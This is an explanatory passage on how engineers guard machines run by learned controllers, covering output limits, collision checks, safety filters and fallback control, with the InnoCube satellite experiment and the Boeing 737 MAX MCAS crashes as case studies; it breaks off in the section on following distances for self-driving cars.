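# Output limits, collision checks and fallback control for learned controllers in safety-critical systems

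## The path from a learned controller's output to the actuators

A learned controller is a trained function, usually a neural network, that computes commands for a machine such as a satellite, aircraft, car or robot arm. Engineers use training when they cannot easily write a good control rule themselves, but nobody can check the resulting controller in advance for every situation the machine may encounter. When a machine's failure can kill people or destroy expensive hardware, engineers therefore put simpler components between the controller and the actuators (the motors, brakes, thrusters and valves that do the physical work). These components limit, check or correct the controller's commands, or take control away from it.

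### The control loop

Control runs in a loop. Sensors take measurements, and an estimator combines them into a state estimate, which consists of the best available values for position, velocity, attitude, fuel and whatever else matters to the task. The controller turns that estimate into a command, and an actuator turns the command into a force or a flow. The machine moves, and the sensors measure again.

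*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette et al., 2026) describes a stack of control loops on a spacecraft. A planner picks tasks, a guidance layer turns them into waypoints, a trajectory layer turns the waypoints into desired positions or attitudes, and a low-level loop sets thrust or the speed of the flywheels that rotate the satellite. A learned controller can sit at any of these levels, so its command may be a task or a waypoint rather than a motor torque. In the paper's flight test on a small satellite, the network output pointing directions and the satellite's attitude control system carried them out. The level matters for protection because a component that receives only waypoints cannot directly enforce a limit on torque.

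The classic hand-designed controller, proportional-derivative control, computes the command u = −k₁x₁ − k₂x₂, where x₁ is the distance from the target, x₂ is the velocity, and an engineer chooses the gains k₁ and k₂. The first term pulls the machine back like a spring, and the second damps the motion. Because the rule is one short formula, an engineer can prove properties of it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) works through the example of a simple mass with both gains set to 1, using the energy-like quantity V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂². Differentiating V along the motion gives −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the target, so V can only fall. A machine that starts inside the ellipse V ≤ 1 therefore stays inside it, provided the actuator can deliver the force the formula prescribes.

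A neural network is harder to analyse. In reinforcement learning, a training program runs thousands to millions of simulated episodes, scores them with a reward function, and adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected score. In imitation learning, it adjusts the weights until the outputs match an expert's recorded commands. The finished network is often small, and Hobbs and colleagues give two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 nodes as typical for control. It is also usually deterministic, so the same observation always produces the same command. But nobody can work out how it will behave by inspecting its weights, and formal verification methods for neural networks still handle only small state spaces and short time horizons.

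### Why a good average sets no bound

Suppose engineers train a network in simulation to brake a car in front of obstacles, and every approach starts at a speed between 0 and 15 m/s. The trained network stops the car reliably in these simulations and earns an excellent average score. If the car later comes down a hill at 25 m/s, the network still outputs a number, but it may be full braking or half throttle, because no training episode rewarded or penalised the output at that speed. With a proportional-derivative rule, an engineer could substitute 25 m/s into the formula beforehand and see the output for any position.

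Averages also hide failures inside the training range. If a clean stop scores 1 and a crash scores −100, a network that crashes once in 100,000 approaches still averages about 0.999. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) makes the same point about statistical safety assessment in general, which misses many dangerous events because they are extreme and therefore rare. This doesn't mean that learned controllers usually misbehave. The satellite network in the 2026 flight test kept its sensor away from the Sun much as the ground simulations had predicted. But good performance under tested conditions doesn't limit the worst command a controller can issue.

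### Safe states and recoverable states

To protect a machine, engineers first define what counts as a violation, usually with inequalities on the machine's state. For example, the distance to the nearest obstacle and the fuel level must both stay above zero. The safe set contains every state that satisfies all of these inequalities now.

A state can be in the safe set even when a collision is unavoidable. Suppose a car is 10 m from a wall, travelling at 20 m/s, with a maximum braking deceleration of 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/2a, or 400/16 = 25 m. The car has touched nothing, so its state is in the safe set, but even under full braking it will hit the wall at about 15 m/s. A recoverable state is one from which some available control keeps the machine in the safe set from then on. For a car that can only brake, a state with gap d and closing speed v is recoverable when v² ≤ 2ad. At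 10 m, the maximum recoverable speed is about 12.6 m/s. On a wet road that halves the braking deceleration, it falls to about 8.9 m/s at the same distance.

Terminology varies between papers. Hobbs and colleagues (2021) and Hsu and colleagues both use "constraint set" for the states that violate no constraint now, and "safe set" for the states from which the machine can continue to avoid violations. Readers should check which meaning a paper intends, because the crash in the example follows from a state that is in the constraint set but outside the safe set.

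Run-time assurance is the general name for components that monitor an unverified controller while it operates and intervene to keep the machine safe. The 2021 tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues describes the mechanism as a function that takes the current state and the controller's command and outputs the command sent to the actuator. That output must keep the machine safe and should otherwise stay as close as possible to the original command. Engineers can retrain or replace the network without redoing the safety proof, which is the main attraction, because the function does not depend on how the controller works inside. The proof does depend on a model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that it no longer holds when the real machine departs significantly from the model. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that the proof also assumes an accurate state estimate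 and a reliable online solver. The survey uses "runtime assurance" more narrowly, for switching to a trusted backup, and reserves "safety filter" for small corrections to a command.

### Following one command

Suppose the same car is 10 m from the wall and moving at 12 m/s, which is still recoverable, and its control loop runs ten times a second. The network malfunctions and outputs an acceleration of 30 m/s².

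The first component is an output limit, which bounds a command's size, rate of change or accumulated effect. If the bound on acceleration is 3 m/s², the limiter reduces a command of 30 m/s² to 3 m/s². This takes one line of code and no data about the surroundings. But without that data, the limiter allows an acceleration of 3 m/s², which is ordinary on an empty road, even when the vehicle is facing a wall.

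A collision check tests whether a proposed motion, including the stop that may have to follow it, keeps clear of surrounding obstacles. After accelerating at 3 m/s² for a tenth of a second, the car would be moving at 12.3 m/s, 8.8 m from the obstacle, and would need nearly 9.5 m to stop, so the check rejects the command. A check that covered only that tenth of a second would have passed the command, because the car hits nothing in that time.

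A safety filter is a run-time assurance component that passes, changes or replaces each command before execution, whereas rejection alone leaves the actuator without a command. It can enforce several constraints together, such as an obstacle distance, a speed limit and a temperature limit, while a collision check covers only collisions. In the example, the acceptable command closest to 3 m/s² is gentle braking at about 1.3 m/s². This only just keeps the car recoverable, and from the next step onwards only full braking will keep it so. Designers who want a gentler stop add a buffer so that the filter acts earlier. A larger buffer causes more false interventions, which are overrides of commands that would have been safe.

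The filter corrects individual commands but does not repair the faulty network that produces them. If the network keeps outputting full throttle, the filter overrides it ten times a second and the car stays stopped in front of the wall, safe but unable to continue driving. The filter may also find no acceptable command, and Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup, or fallback, controller for that case. This controller is simpler and better verified than the learned one, and takes over when the system rejects the learned one. Designers often trigger the change with a trip, which automatically disconnects the learned controller when a monitored quantity crosses a limit.

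The components described so far typically use the same sensors and rely on assumptions that engineers fixed in advance. If the sensors miss a wall, the collision check, the filter and the fallback controller may all miss it. Human takeover, the transfer of control to a pilot, driver or operator, adds information from outside the loop, such as what a driver sees through the windscreen. On some systems, a human supervisor can also take more limited actions, such as changing the protection's sensitivity, switching it off or triggering a recovery by hand. Unlike most of the automatic components, a person needs time to notice and react.

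### Explicit and implicit monitoring

Every automatic component except a plain output limit needs a way to judge whether a state is acceptable, using either an explicit or an implicit monitor. An explicit monitor evaluates a formula for the recoverable states. For the car, the formula is 2ad − v² ≥ 0, which a cheap processor can compute quickly. An implicit monitor instead simulates the machine forward under a chosen fallback manoeuvre, here full braking, and accepts the state if the whole simulated path stays in the safe set and ends somewhere known to be harmless. For a car, that means standing still. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its designers might use a circular holding pattern, and a satellite's designers might use an orbit that stays clear of its neighbour.

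The two methods agree for the car, but for most machines the formula is hard to find. Hsu and colleagues report that the standard numerical method for finding the largest set of recoverable states needs exponentially more computation as state variables are added, which limits it to systems with about six. A rigid body moving freely in space has twelve. Engineers can instead use a smaller set that they can prove is recoverable, like the ellipse V ≤ 1 above, but a monitor built on it will also reject some recoverable states.

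An implicit monitor simulates a single manoeuvre for a few seconds, which is much easier than working out an explicit formula for the safe states beforehand. If a new obstacle appears, the monitor only has to include it in the next simulation. However, errors in the model and the sensor readings grow as the simulated path gets longer, and a monitor that tests the path at separate instants can miss a violation between them. An implicit monitor also ignores manoeuvres it does not simulate, so one that simulates only braking will reject some states from which the car could easily steer around the obstacle. In practice, designers combine the two methods. They usually use an explicit formula to define the harmless states in which the simulation must end, and a larger set of these states shortens the simulation needed to reach it.

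### Recovery and reversion

Interventions also differ in purpose. Hobbs and colleagues (2026) distinguish recovery, which prevents one specific violation, from reversion, which hands control to another controller that can also finish the task.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter is a recovery system, and the controller it guards against is a human pilot. It is designed to prevent a crash and can't fly the rest of the sortie. The 2021 tutorial recounts an incident over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot blacked out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. Around the third call, the system rolled the wings level and pulled up, saving the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It had simulated that manoeuvre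 against a terrain map, which makes it an implicit monitor too.

*Towards Run-time Assurance of Advanced Propulsion Algorithms* (Wong, Schierman and colleagues, 2014) describes a simulated jet engine that could revert from an advanced controller, which regulates estimated thrust directly, to a traditional one, which regulates a measured pressure ratio. A monitor tripped if an engine quantity crossed a fixed limit, such as a fan speed of 4,200 rpm, or if the advanced controller's internal estimates differed from the sensor readings by more than 1%. After a trip, the traditional controller took over running the engine. The engine also had its own limits on fuel flow, and the team set the monitor's limits tighter so that the switch would happen before any fuel limit took effect. The order of components in the car example is convenient for explanation, but designers change it when they have reason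 to, as they did here.

### From Simplex to current safety filters

An early source for the switching arrangement, which became the Simplex architecture, is *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995). In this architecture, a complex controller normally runs the system and a simple, trusted one is kept as a backup. Lui Sha restated the idea in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001), and Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. A gentler form of intervention came in 2014, when Aaron Ames and colleagues combined control barrier functions, a type of explicit safety formula, with a small optimisation problem that changes each command as little as possible. The standards body ASTM International published a standard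 for unmanned aircraft based on the Simplex pattern in 2017, and its 2021 revision allowed for other filters. By 2026 researchers were fitting filters around end-to-end policies, networks that go straight from sensor data to commands, as in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026). They were also training the filters themselves, as in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026). Learning helps with machines too complex for a hand-derived formula, but the filter then has the same problem it was meant to solve. Hsu and colleagues warn that a filter whose monitor is a neural network has no guarantee on its own.

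## Limits on the size, rate and accumulated effect of commands

An output limit is the simplest component to put between a learned controller and its actuators, and the easiest to verify. An engineer can read a single line of code and confirm that no command above the limit will reach the actuators, whatever network produced it. Choosing what to limit is harder, because a series of commands that each stay within the limit can still put the machine in a dangerous state, and a limit can also block a command that the machine needs.

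### Five kinds of limit

Saturation bounds the size of each command. If the controller outputs u, the limiter sends min(u_max, max(u_min, u)), so a command above u_max becomes u_max and one below u_min becomes u_min.

A rate limit restricts how much the command can change from one control step to the next: |uₖ − uₖ₋₁| ≤ rΔt, where Δt is the length of a step and r is the maximum change per second. If the car from the earlier example has r = 10 m/s³ and ten control steps per second, its acceleration can change by at most 1 m/s² per step, which prevents violent jerks. But going from an acceleration of 3 m/s² to full braking at 8 m/s² then takes 1.1 seconds. At 12 m/s, the car covers more than 10 m in that time, which is enough to hit the wall. Designers can avoid this by letting braking build up faster than throttle.

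A state-dependent envelope replaces fixed limits with a set of permitted commands, U(x), that software computes from the machine's current state x. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint*, Yang and Ben-Larbi (2026) simulated a satellite whose telescope must stay outside a cone around a bright object such as the Sun. A fixed cap limited torque to 2 N·m on each axis, and at every control step the software also ruled out torques that would bring the telescope into the cone. It could therefore forbid a torque when the telescope was swinging towards the Sun but allow the same torque when the telescope pointed away. Unlike a fixed cap, the envelope depends on accurate sensors and an accurate model.

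A cap on stored energy or momentum bounds a running total. Satellites commonly turn using reaction wheels, flywheels that a motor spins one way to turn the body the other way. Torque on a wheel accumulates as angular momentum h = Jω, where J is the wheel's moment of inertia (its resistance to changes in rotation) and ω is its speed. For torque commands τₖ applied over time steps Δt, the limit is |h₀ + Στₖ Δt| ≤ h_max, where h₀ is the initial momentum. Because J is fixed, capping wheel speed also caps momentum. A limiter can enforce the cap by bounding the next command, τₖ ≤ (h_max − hₖ)/Δt. With a cap of 1,500 rpm and one-second steps, a wheel already turning at 1,450 rpm can speed up by at most 50 rpm/s in that direction, though it can still slow down at full torque.

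A time limit, t − t₀ ≤ T, lets the controller act only for a fixed period. Together with saturation, it bounds the accumulated command at u_max T, but this bound is often too loose to be useful. A torque that speeds a wheel up by 100 rpm every second would add 90,000 rpm in 15 minutes, so a 15-minute limit would not adequately restrain the wheel. Time limits work better against slow problems such as a draining battery.

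The same limit can bound the size of one quantity and the rate of change of another. Capping a wheel's acceleration at 100 rpm/s limits the size of the torque and how fast the wheel's speed can change, but not the speed itself.

### Clipping and scaling

A limiter on a machine with several actuators can treat them separately or together. Suppose a controller requests torques of (300, 60, 30) on three axes, each with a cap of 100. Clipping caps each axis separately and gives (100, 60, 30). Scaling multiplies all three torques by the largest factor that brings every axis within its cap, here one third, and gives (100, 20, 10).

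Clipping, unlike scaling, can change the direction of the requested torque. The angle θ between the requested torque (300, 60, 30) and the clipped torque (100, 60, 30) satisfies cos θ = 34,500 / (307.4 × 120.4) ≈ 0.93, so clipping has turned the torque by about 21 degrees. The satellite therefore starts to rotate about a different axis than it would have under the requested torque, and it may pass through attitudes that the request would have avoided.

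However, scaling lets one excessive request weaken all the others. If a fault drives the first output to 3,000, scaling gives (100, 2, 1) and the machine almost loses control of the two healthy axes, while clipping still gives (100, 60, 30). Scaling therefore suits a controller whose requests are sound but too large, while clipping is better at containing a single bad output. A limiter cannot distinguish these cases from the requested values alone.

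### The LeLaR experiment on the InnoCube satellite

Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (*LeLaR*, 2025) used clipping in what they describe as the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. They tested it on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite developed by universities in Würzburg and Berlin and launched in January 2025. The satellite has three reaction wheels at right angles to one another, and its control loop runs once per second. The learned controller is a small network trained entirely in simulation. It outputs one torque for each wheel, and at full output it would command a wheel acceleration of about 336 rpm/s.

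The team's failure analysis identified fast spinning as the main danger. Rotation above 20 degrees per second can stress the satellite's flexible antenna rods, degrade its radio link and make its solar panels less effective. The engineers therefore put the network inside what they call a Safety Cage, which clips torque and wheel speed to hard limits and includes a monitor. The monitor runs in parallel with the control loop and compares telemetry with rules that operators can change by radio. If the satellite turns faster than 20 degrees per second on any axis, the monitor shuts the controller down at once.

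After such a trip, InnoCube goes into an idle state, where it sends no actuator commands, and later switches the wheels off. It can do this because the solar panels on its long sides produce enough power even while it tumbles. This makes the choice of fallback state unusually easy. An operator has to reset and reconfigure the satellite before the next experiment. The team also limited each experiment to 15 minutes, for safety and to save power.

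In the first test, on 30 October 2025, software capped the wheels at 1,000 rpm on the X and Y axes and 500 rpm on Z. It also clipped the commanded torque to 100 rpm/s and the applied torque to 50 rpm/s. Training had not included this clipping, but the network still brought all three axes to within 1 degree of the target in 114 seconds and held them there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recording. The team then relaxed the limits to 100 rpm/s of applied torque and wheel speeds of 1,500 rpm on X and Y and 700 rpm on Z, and flew a version of the network retrained in a simulation that included the limits.

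On 17 December that version carried out seven manoeuvres in a row and settled within 1 degree on every axis each time, after 44 to 96 seconds. InnoCube's conventional proportional-derivative controller had flown the same commands two days earlier and met the 1-degree criterion in three of the seven manoeuvres. It succeeded in all seven only when the team widened the criterion to 1.8 degrees. On a more varied list of six manoeuvres, the network settled in all of them and the conventional controller in two.

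Djebko and colleagues rightly do not present this as a direct comparison of performance. They trained the network for an accuracy of 1 degree, whereas engineers tuned the conventional controller by hand for a mission that never needed better than 17 degrees, and nobody adjusted it after launch. The conventional controller also moved the wheels more smoothly than the network did. Both controllers used an attitude estimate that the satellite obtained by adding up gyroscope readings, with no external reference, so the errors are relative to that estimate.

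The Safety Cage never tripped during the experiments. This is good evidence that the network behaved well in these manoeuvres, but it also means that the experiments did not test in orbit how the shutdown responds to a bad command from the network.

### Why the wheel-speed cap does not enforce the rotation limit

Djebko and colleagues point out that limits on torque and wheel speed also limit how fast the satellite can turn. They do not give the resulting figures, but these can be calculated from their published values. If a wheel and the satellite both start at rest, their angular momenta cancel as the wheel speeds up, so the body turns at ω_body = (J/I) ω_wheel, where J is the wheel's moment of inertia, 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ kg m², and I is the body's moment of inertia about the wheel's axis. One rpm equals 6 degrees per second.

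| Axis | Body inertia (kg m²) | Cap in first test | Resulting body rate | Later cap | Resulting body rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.0428 | 1,000 rpm | 8.0°/s | 1,500 rpm | 11.9°/s |
| Y | 0.0422 | 1,000 rpm | 8.1°/s | 1,500 rpm | 12.1°/s |
| Z | 0.00985 | 500 rpm | 17.3°/s | 700 rpm | 24.2°/s |

InnoCube is long and thin, so it turns much more easily about its long axis, Z. Under the limits of the first test, a wheel going from rest to its cap could not have pushed the satellite past 20 degrees per second on any axis. Under the relaxed limits, the Z wheel could reach the critical speed of about 578 rpm in less than six seconds at 100 rpm/s, with every torque command within its limit.

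The calculation assumes a favourable case in which everything starts at rest. If the X wheel is already turning at 1,500 rpm while the body is still, driving it to 1,500 rpm in the opposite direction turns the body at about 24 degrees per second. A satellite that is already rotating when the controller takes over can also exceed the limit sooner. The wheel-speed cap alone therefore does not enforce the rotation limit, and InnoCube needed the separate monitor on the measured rate.

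### Repeated commands and the Boeing 737 MAX

Software that limited each command but not their combined effect also contributed to two airliner crashes. That software had no learned component, but a limiter around a neural network could easily have the same flaw.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. In some unusual manoeuvres they make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor reported a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

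According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the design before the aircraft returned to service, FAA (2020), MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second and by at most 2.5 degrees per command. The maximum was smaller at higher speeds, where the stabilizer is more effective. The original design thus had a rate limit, a size limit and a state-dependent envelope. But each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed increment from its current position. If the pilots moved it back with the electric trim switches on the control wheel and released them, MCAS reset. Five seconds later, if the angle reading from the sensor was still high, it issued another command.

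With a working sensor, MCAS would return the stabilizer to its original position once the angle of attack fell. With the sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS could not detect that fall and did not reverse its command. Even a brief or partial correction by the pilots re-armed the system. If MCAS moves the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees and the pilots reverse only 2, the aircraft is half a degree further out of trim after each cycle, and five cycles add up to another full command. MCAS did not track the total movement it had commanded, which could reach 50 degrees nose-down after twenty commands.

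*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, describes what happened on the flights. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The first automatic nose-down movement lasted 10 seconds, close to the 9.3 seconds needed to move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second. Later in the flight, there were more than 20 such movements over six minutes. The crew countered each of them, but not fully at the end, and all 189 people on board died. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, switched off the stabilizer's electric trim motor, trimmed by hand and landed.

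On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The captain only partly countered the first automatic movement, and a second began about five seconds after he stopped trimming. The crew then apparently switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was still out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder shows two short electric trim inputs, which suggests that the motor was on again. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

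Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would quickly notice and correct an erroneous activation. Bellamy (2019) reports the findings of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that the FAA invited nine other national regulators to join. According to the panel, the certification work assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds, during which the stabilizer would move only a little over 1 degree. The panel found no studies supporting the guidance on reaction times. It also found that the design lacked what it called limits of authority.

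Accounts differ on how far Boeing's simulator tests went. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had assessed an activation up to MCAS's maximum authority of 2.5 degrees. But *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that the engineers had considered only three seconds of activation, or 0.81 degrees. Findings on the Lion Air crash reproduced by AirInsight also state that the simulator tests never included a movement to the 2.5-degree limit. Even if Boeing's account is correct, that limit applied to a single command, and the Indonesian report found that the engineers had not considered multiple erroneous activations.

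The redesign added the missing limits. MCAS can now activate only once each time the measured angle of attack rises above the threshold, and its total nose-down movement during that event cannot exceed the limit for one command. If the limit is 2.5 degrees and MCAS has moved the stabilizer by 1.5 degrees when the pilots start trimming, it can later add at most 1 degree. It resets only after the measured angle has fallen well below the threshold, and the pilots' trim switches no longer reset it.

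Boeing also changed the software to disable MCAS when the stabilizer moves beyond a reference position, so that the pilots can still control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone. The limit per event does not ensure this, because a reading that kept rising and falling across the threshold could start a new event each time. MCAS also now compares the readings from the two sensors and does not use them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.

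### Side effects of limits

A limit restricts good commands as well as bad ones, so it can reduce the machine's control authority, which is the force available to change its motion. It can even invalidate the safety proof of a conventional controller. For example, the controller for the simple mass in the first section applies the force u = −x₁ − x₂, which provably keeps the mass inside the ellipse V ≤ 1. Suppose a limiter caps the force at 0.5. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.6, V is 0.9, so the mass is inside the ellipse, and the controller commands a force of −1.2, which would make V fall. The limiter clips this force to −0.5, so V instead rises at a rate of 0.216, and the mass leaves the ellipse in less than half a second.

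The engineer can repair the proof by restricting it to the smaller ellipse V ≤ 0.15. Inside it, the formula never outputs a force above 0.5, so the limiter never acts and V still falls. Because of the cap, the proof now covers a much smaller set of starting states.

A limit on accumulated effect can suddenly leave a controller unable to act in one direction. When a reaction wheel reaches its speed cap, it can no longer apply torque in that direction, even though the torque limit would allow it. The satellite regains full control of that axis only after the wheel has slowed down. InnoCube can unload its wheels with magnetorquers, weak coils that push against the Earth's magnetic field. Djebko and colleagues planned to have a network handle the unloading too, but dropped this from the first tests because the manoeuvre would have taken more than 2,000 seconds, much longer than a ground pass.

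Oscillation is another side effect. A controller that responds strongly to small errors will often hit the limit in one direction and then the other, which engineers call bang-bang control. On InnoCube's Z axis, by the same arithmetic as before, one second at 100 rpm/s changes the body's rotation by about 3.5 degrees per second and turns the satellite by about 1.7 degrees. A network that corrected every small error at full torque could not stay within 1 degree of its target. For this reason, Djebko and colleagues penalised large changes between successive commands during retraining.

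An external rate limit also smooths the commands, but it delays them. Suppose a limiter lets the torque change by at most 20 units per second, and the controller switches the requested torque from +100 to −100 as the machine approaches its target. The torque takes five seconds to fall to zero, and until then it keeps pushing the machine towards the target. The machine overshoots, and the correction in the other direction is delayed too. If the delay is long enough compared with the machine's own motion, each overshoot is larger than the last.

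Problems also arise when a controller operates as if its command had been carried out unchanged. The classic case is a controller with an integral term, which adds up past errors to correct a persistent one. Suppose the term grows by 10 units per second while an error lasts, and the actuator's cap is 100. After 30 seconds the term is at 300, although the actuator has been at its cap since the tenth second. If the error then reverses, the term takes another 20 seconds to fall to 100, and until then the actuator stays at full power in the wrong direction. Engineers call this windup, and the usual remedy is to stop adding up errors while the output is at its limit.

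A neural network can make a similar mistake if its inputs include its own past commands. InnoCube's network receives two consecutive states of the satellite and the last wheel command, so it can infer how strongly the satellite responds. If it received the requested torque of 300 when the wheel had executed only 100, the satellite would appear to respond a third as strongly as it really does, and the network might command more torque to compensate. Djebko and colleagues avoid this by feeding back the last executed command.

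A command can also fail after it has passed the limiter. On 8 December 2025, InnoCube's X-axis wheel twice in a row did not respond to positive torque commands for several seconds and then suddenly jumped in speed. The network's inputs include the measured wheel speeds, so a command without effect is visible at the next step. The network kept overall control and settled after 132 seconds. However, the speed measurements were unreliable below about 350 rpm, where they could jump by more than 150 rpm.

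## Checking a proposed motion for collisions

Unlike an output limit, a collision check takes the machine's surroundings into account. The software represents the machine and the obstacles as geometric shapes and predicts how the machine will move under the command. It then finds the smallest clearance along that motion and subtracts a margin for errors. It accepts the command if any clearance remains and rejects it otherwise.

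### Shapes, clearances and margins

Spheres are the fastest shapes to check. If two spheres have radii r₁ and r₂ and their centres are a distance D apart, the clearance between them is D − r₁ − r₂, and a negative value means they overlap. The spheres must cover the whole machine, so they also enclose some empty space. A single sphere around a forearm 400 mm long and 80 mm thick sticks out 164 mm beyond the middle of the arm, so the check would reject many harmless motions. Five smaller spheres in a row stick out only about 17 mm.

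Ellipsoids fit long parts better. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) covers the gripper, wrist and forearm of a robot arm with five ellipsoids. (A VLA, or vision-language-action, model is a learned controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions.) Triangle meshes follow the surface even more closely, but computing the distance between two meshes takes longer.

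A distance field divides space into small cells and stores the distance from each one to the nearest obstacle. Checking a point on the machine then takes one lookup, however many obstacles there are, instead of comparisons between pairs of shapes. Software can build the field from camera or laser scanner data without recognising the objects. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a related field, which is zero on obstacle surfaces and positive in free space, at sample points spread over the arm. If every part of the arm's surface lies within 2 cm of a sample point, enlarging every obstacle by 2 cm also protects the surface between the points.

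Smaller cells describe clutter better but take longer to update. For a workspace 2.4 m on each side, the team measured 6.5 milliseconds per update with 3 cm cells and 262 milliseconds with 1 cm cells. A tool moving at 1.5 m/s travels 39 cm in 262 milliseconds. The team therefore used coarse cells for the whole workspace and fine cells only around the task, and each update took 8.5 milliseconds.

A machine's shape changes when it picks something up, so Wilkinson and colleagues add sample points around the held object. In their simulations, this raised the share of collision-free episodes from 76.7% to 91.2%.

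The margin has to cover errors in the measured positions of the obstacles and the machine, and any difference between the commanded and actual motion. If these come to 40 mm in total, a 100 mm gap between two boxes leaves only 20 mm for the tool after the margin is applied on both sides. The check will then make a false intervention by rejecting a 30 mm gripper that would have fitted through easily.

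### Motion between two checks

The simplest check predicts the machine's position at separate instants and tests each position for overlap with obstacles. A tool moving at 1.5 m/s and checked every 20 milliseconds travels 30 mm between checks, so it can pass through a post 20 mm thick undetected if it is thin enough. A blade 5 mm thick in the direction of travel overlaps the post over 25 mm of its path, so a check every 30 mm misses about one pass in six. If the tool is at least 10 mm thick, at least one check will detect the overlap.

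Checking more often reduces how far the machine moves between checks, but requiring extra clearance can also prevent missed collisions. If every point on the path lies within 15 mm of a checked position, 15 mm of clearance at each check rules out contact in between. The software can also use the measured clearance to decide when to check next. If the nearest fixed obstacle is 300 mm away and no part of the machine moves faster than 1.5 m/s, the machine cannot reach it for 0.2 seconds, so the software can skip ahead 0.2 seconds in the predicted motion.

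A continuous check tests the swept volume, which is all the space the machine occupies during an interval. A sphere moving in a straight line sweeps out a cylinder with rounded ends, whose clearance is easy to compute. Robot arms rotate about their joints and sweep more complicated volumes, so software usually encloses these in a slightly larger, simpler shape. The check then never misses a collision if the predicted motion is right, but it rejects some safe motions.

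In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues use this approach on a one-tenth-scale racing car. A learned controller chooses the steering angle. At every control step, the software computes a chain of boxes that contains every state the car can reach over a short horizon if the current command stays fixed. If a box overlaps a wall or a traffic cone, a safety controller takes over. The learned controller gets control back only after its commands have passed the check for 25 control steps, or 1.25 seconds. The first boxes computed are large but already contain every reachable state. Further computation only shrinks them, so the software has a valid answer even if it runs out of time.

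The method assumes that obstacles are stationary and checks for collisions only within the chosen horizon. The horizon must therefore be long enough for the safety controller to avoid any obstacle that appears at the end of it.

### Room to stop

The check must also cover the stop that may have to follow the motion. In the earlier example of the car and the wall, the brakes acted at once, so a car with speed v and deceleration a needed only v²/(2a), which is the braking time v/a multiplied by the average speed v/2. Real brakes take effect after a delay t, which includes the time for sensing and computing, and the machine covers another v·t in that time. The clearance it needs is

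d = v·t + v²/(2a).

At 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 0.15 + 0.225 = 0.375 m. At twice the speed it is 1.2 m, more than three times as much, because the braking distance (the second term) grows with the square of the speed.

Solving the equation for v gives the highest speed that a given clearance allows, v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at. With 0.2 m of clearance, the same machine may move at up to 1 m/s. The check can therefore slow the machine gradually as it approaches an obstacle instead of only accepting or rejecting commands. The value of a must be the worst-case braking deceleration, for example with the heaviest load.

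### Obstacles that move

If obstacles can move, a machine that stops in time may still stop where a person is about to put a hand. The software can calculate everywhere the hand could be by then, even though it cannot know where the hand will go. If sensors locate the hand to within 20 mm and it moves no faster than 2 m/s, then after τ seconds it must be within 0.02 + 2τ metres of its measured position. The tool in the previous example needs 0.1 + 1.5/5 = 0.4 seconds to stop, and in that time the hand could move to anywhere within 0.82 m of its measured position.

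For each short time interval, the check compares this worst-case region with the space that the machine will occupy during that interval. It accepts the motion if the two do not overlap in any interval before the machine has stopped. If the check instead compared the machine's whole path with the final ball, it would reject motions that leave the area long before the hand could arrive.

A check could instead predict one likely path for the hand from its recent movement. This leaves the machine much more space but gives no guarantee if the person suddenly changes direction. The worst-case region's guarantee holds as long as the assumed speed limit and measurement error are correct.

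### Following distance on the road

Worst-case regions quickly become unusable in traffic. A car on a motorway with vehicles on all sides cannot escape if one of them swerves into it, so a rule that excluded every possible collision would prevent the car from driving there. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) therefore limits what a car has to expect from other road users. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), requires a car never to cause a collision and to allow for reasonable mistakes by others. All three authors work at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance systems.

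For one car following another, the model assumes that the leader may brake at up to a_max,brake. The follower takes a response time ρ to react, during which it may still accelerate at up to a_max,accel, and then brakes at a_min,brake or harder. The smallest safe gap is the distance the follower needs to stop minus the leader's braking distance:

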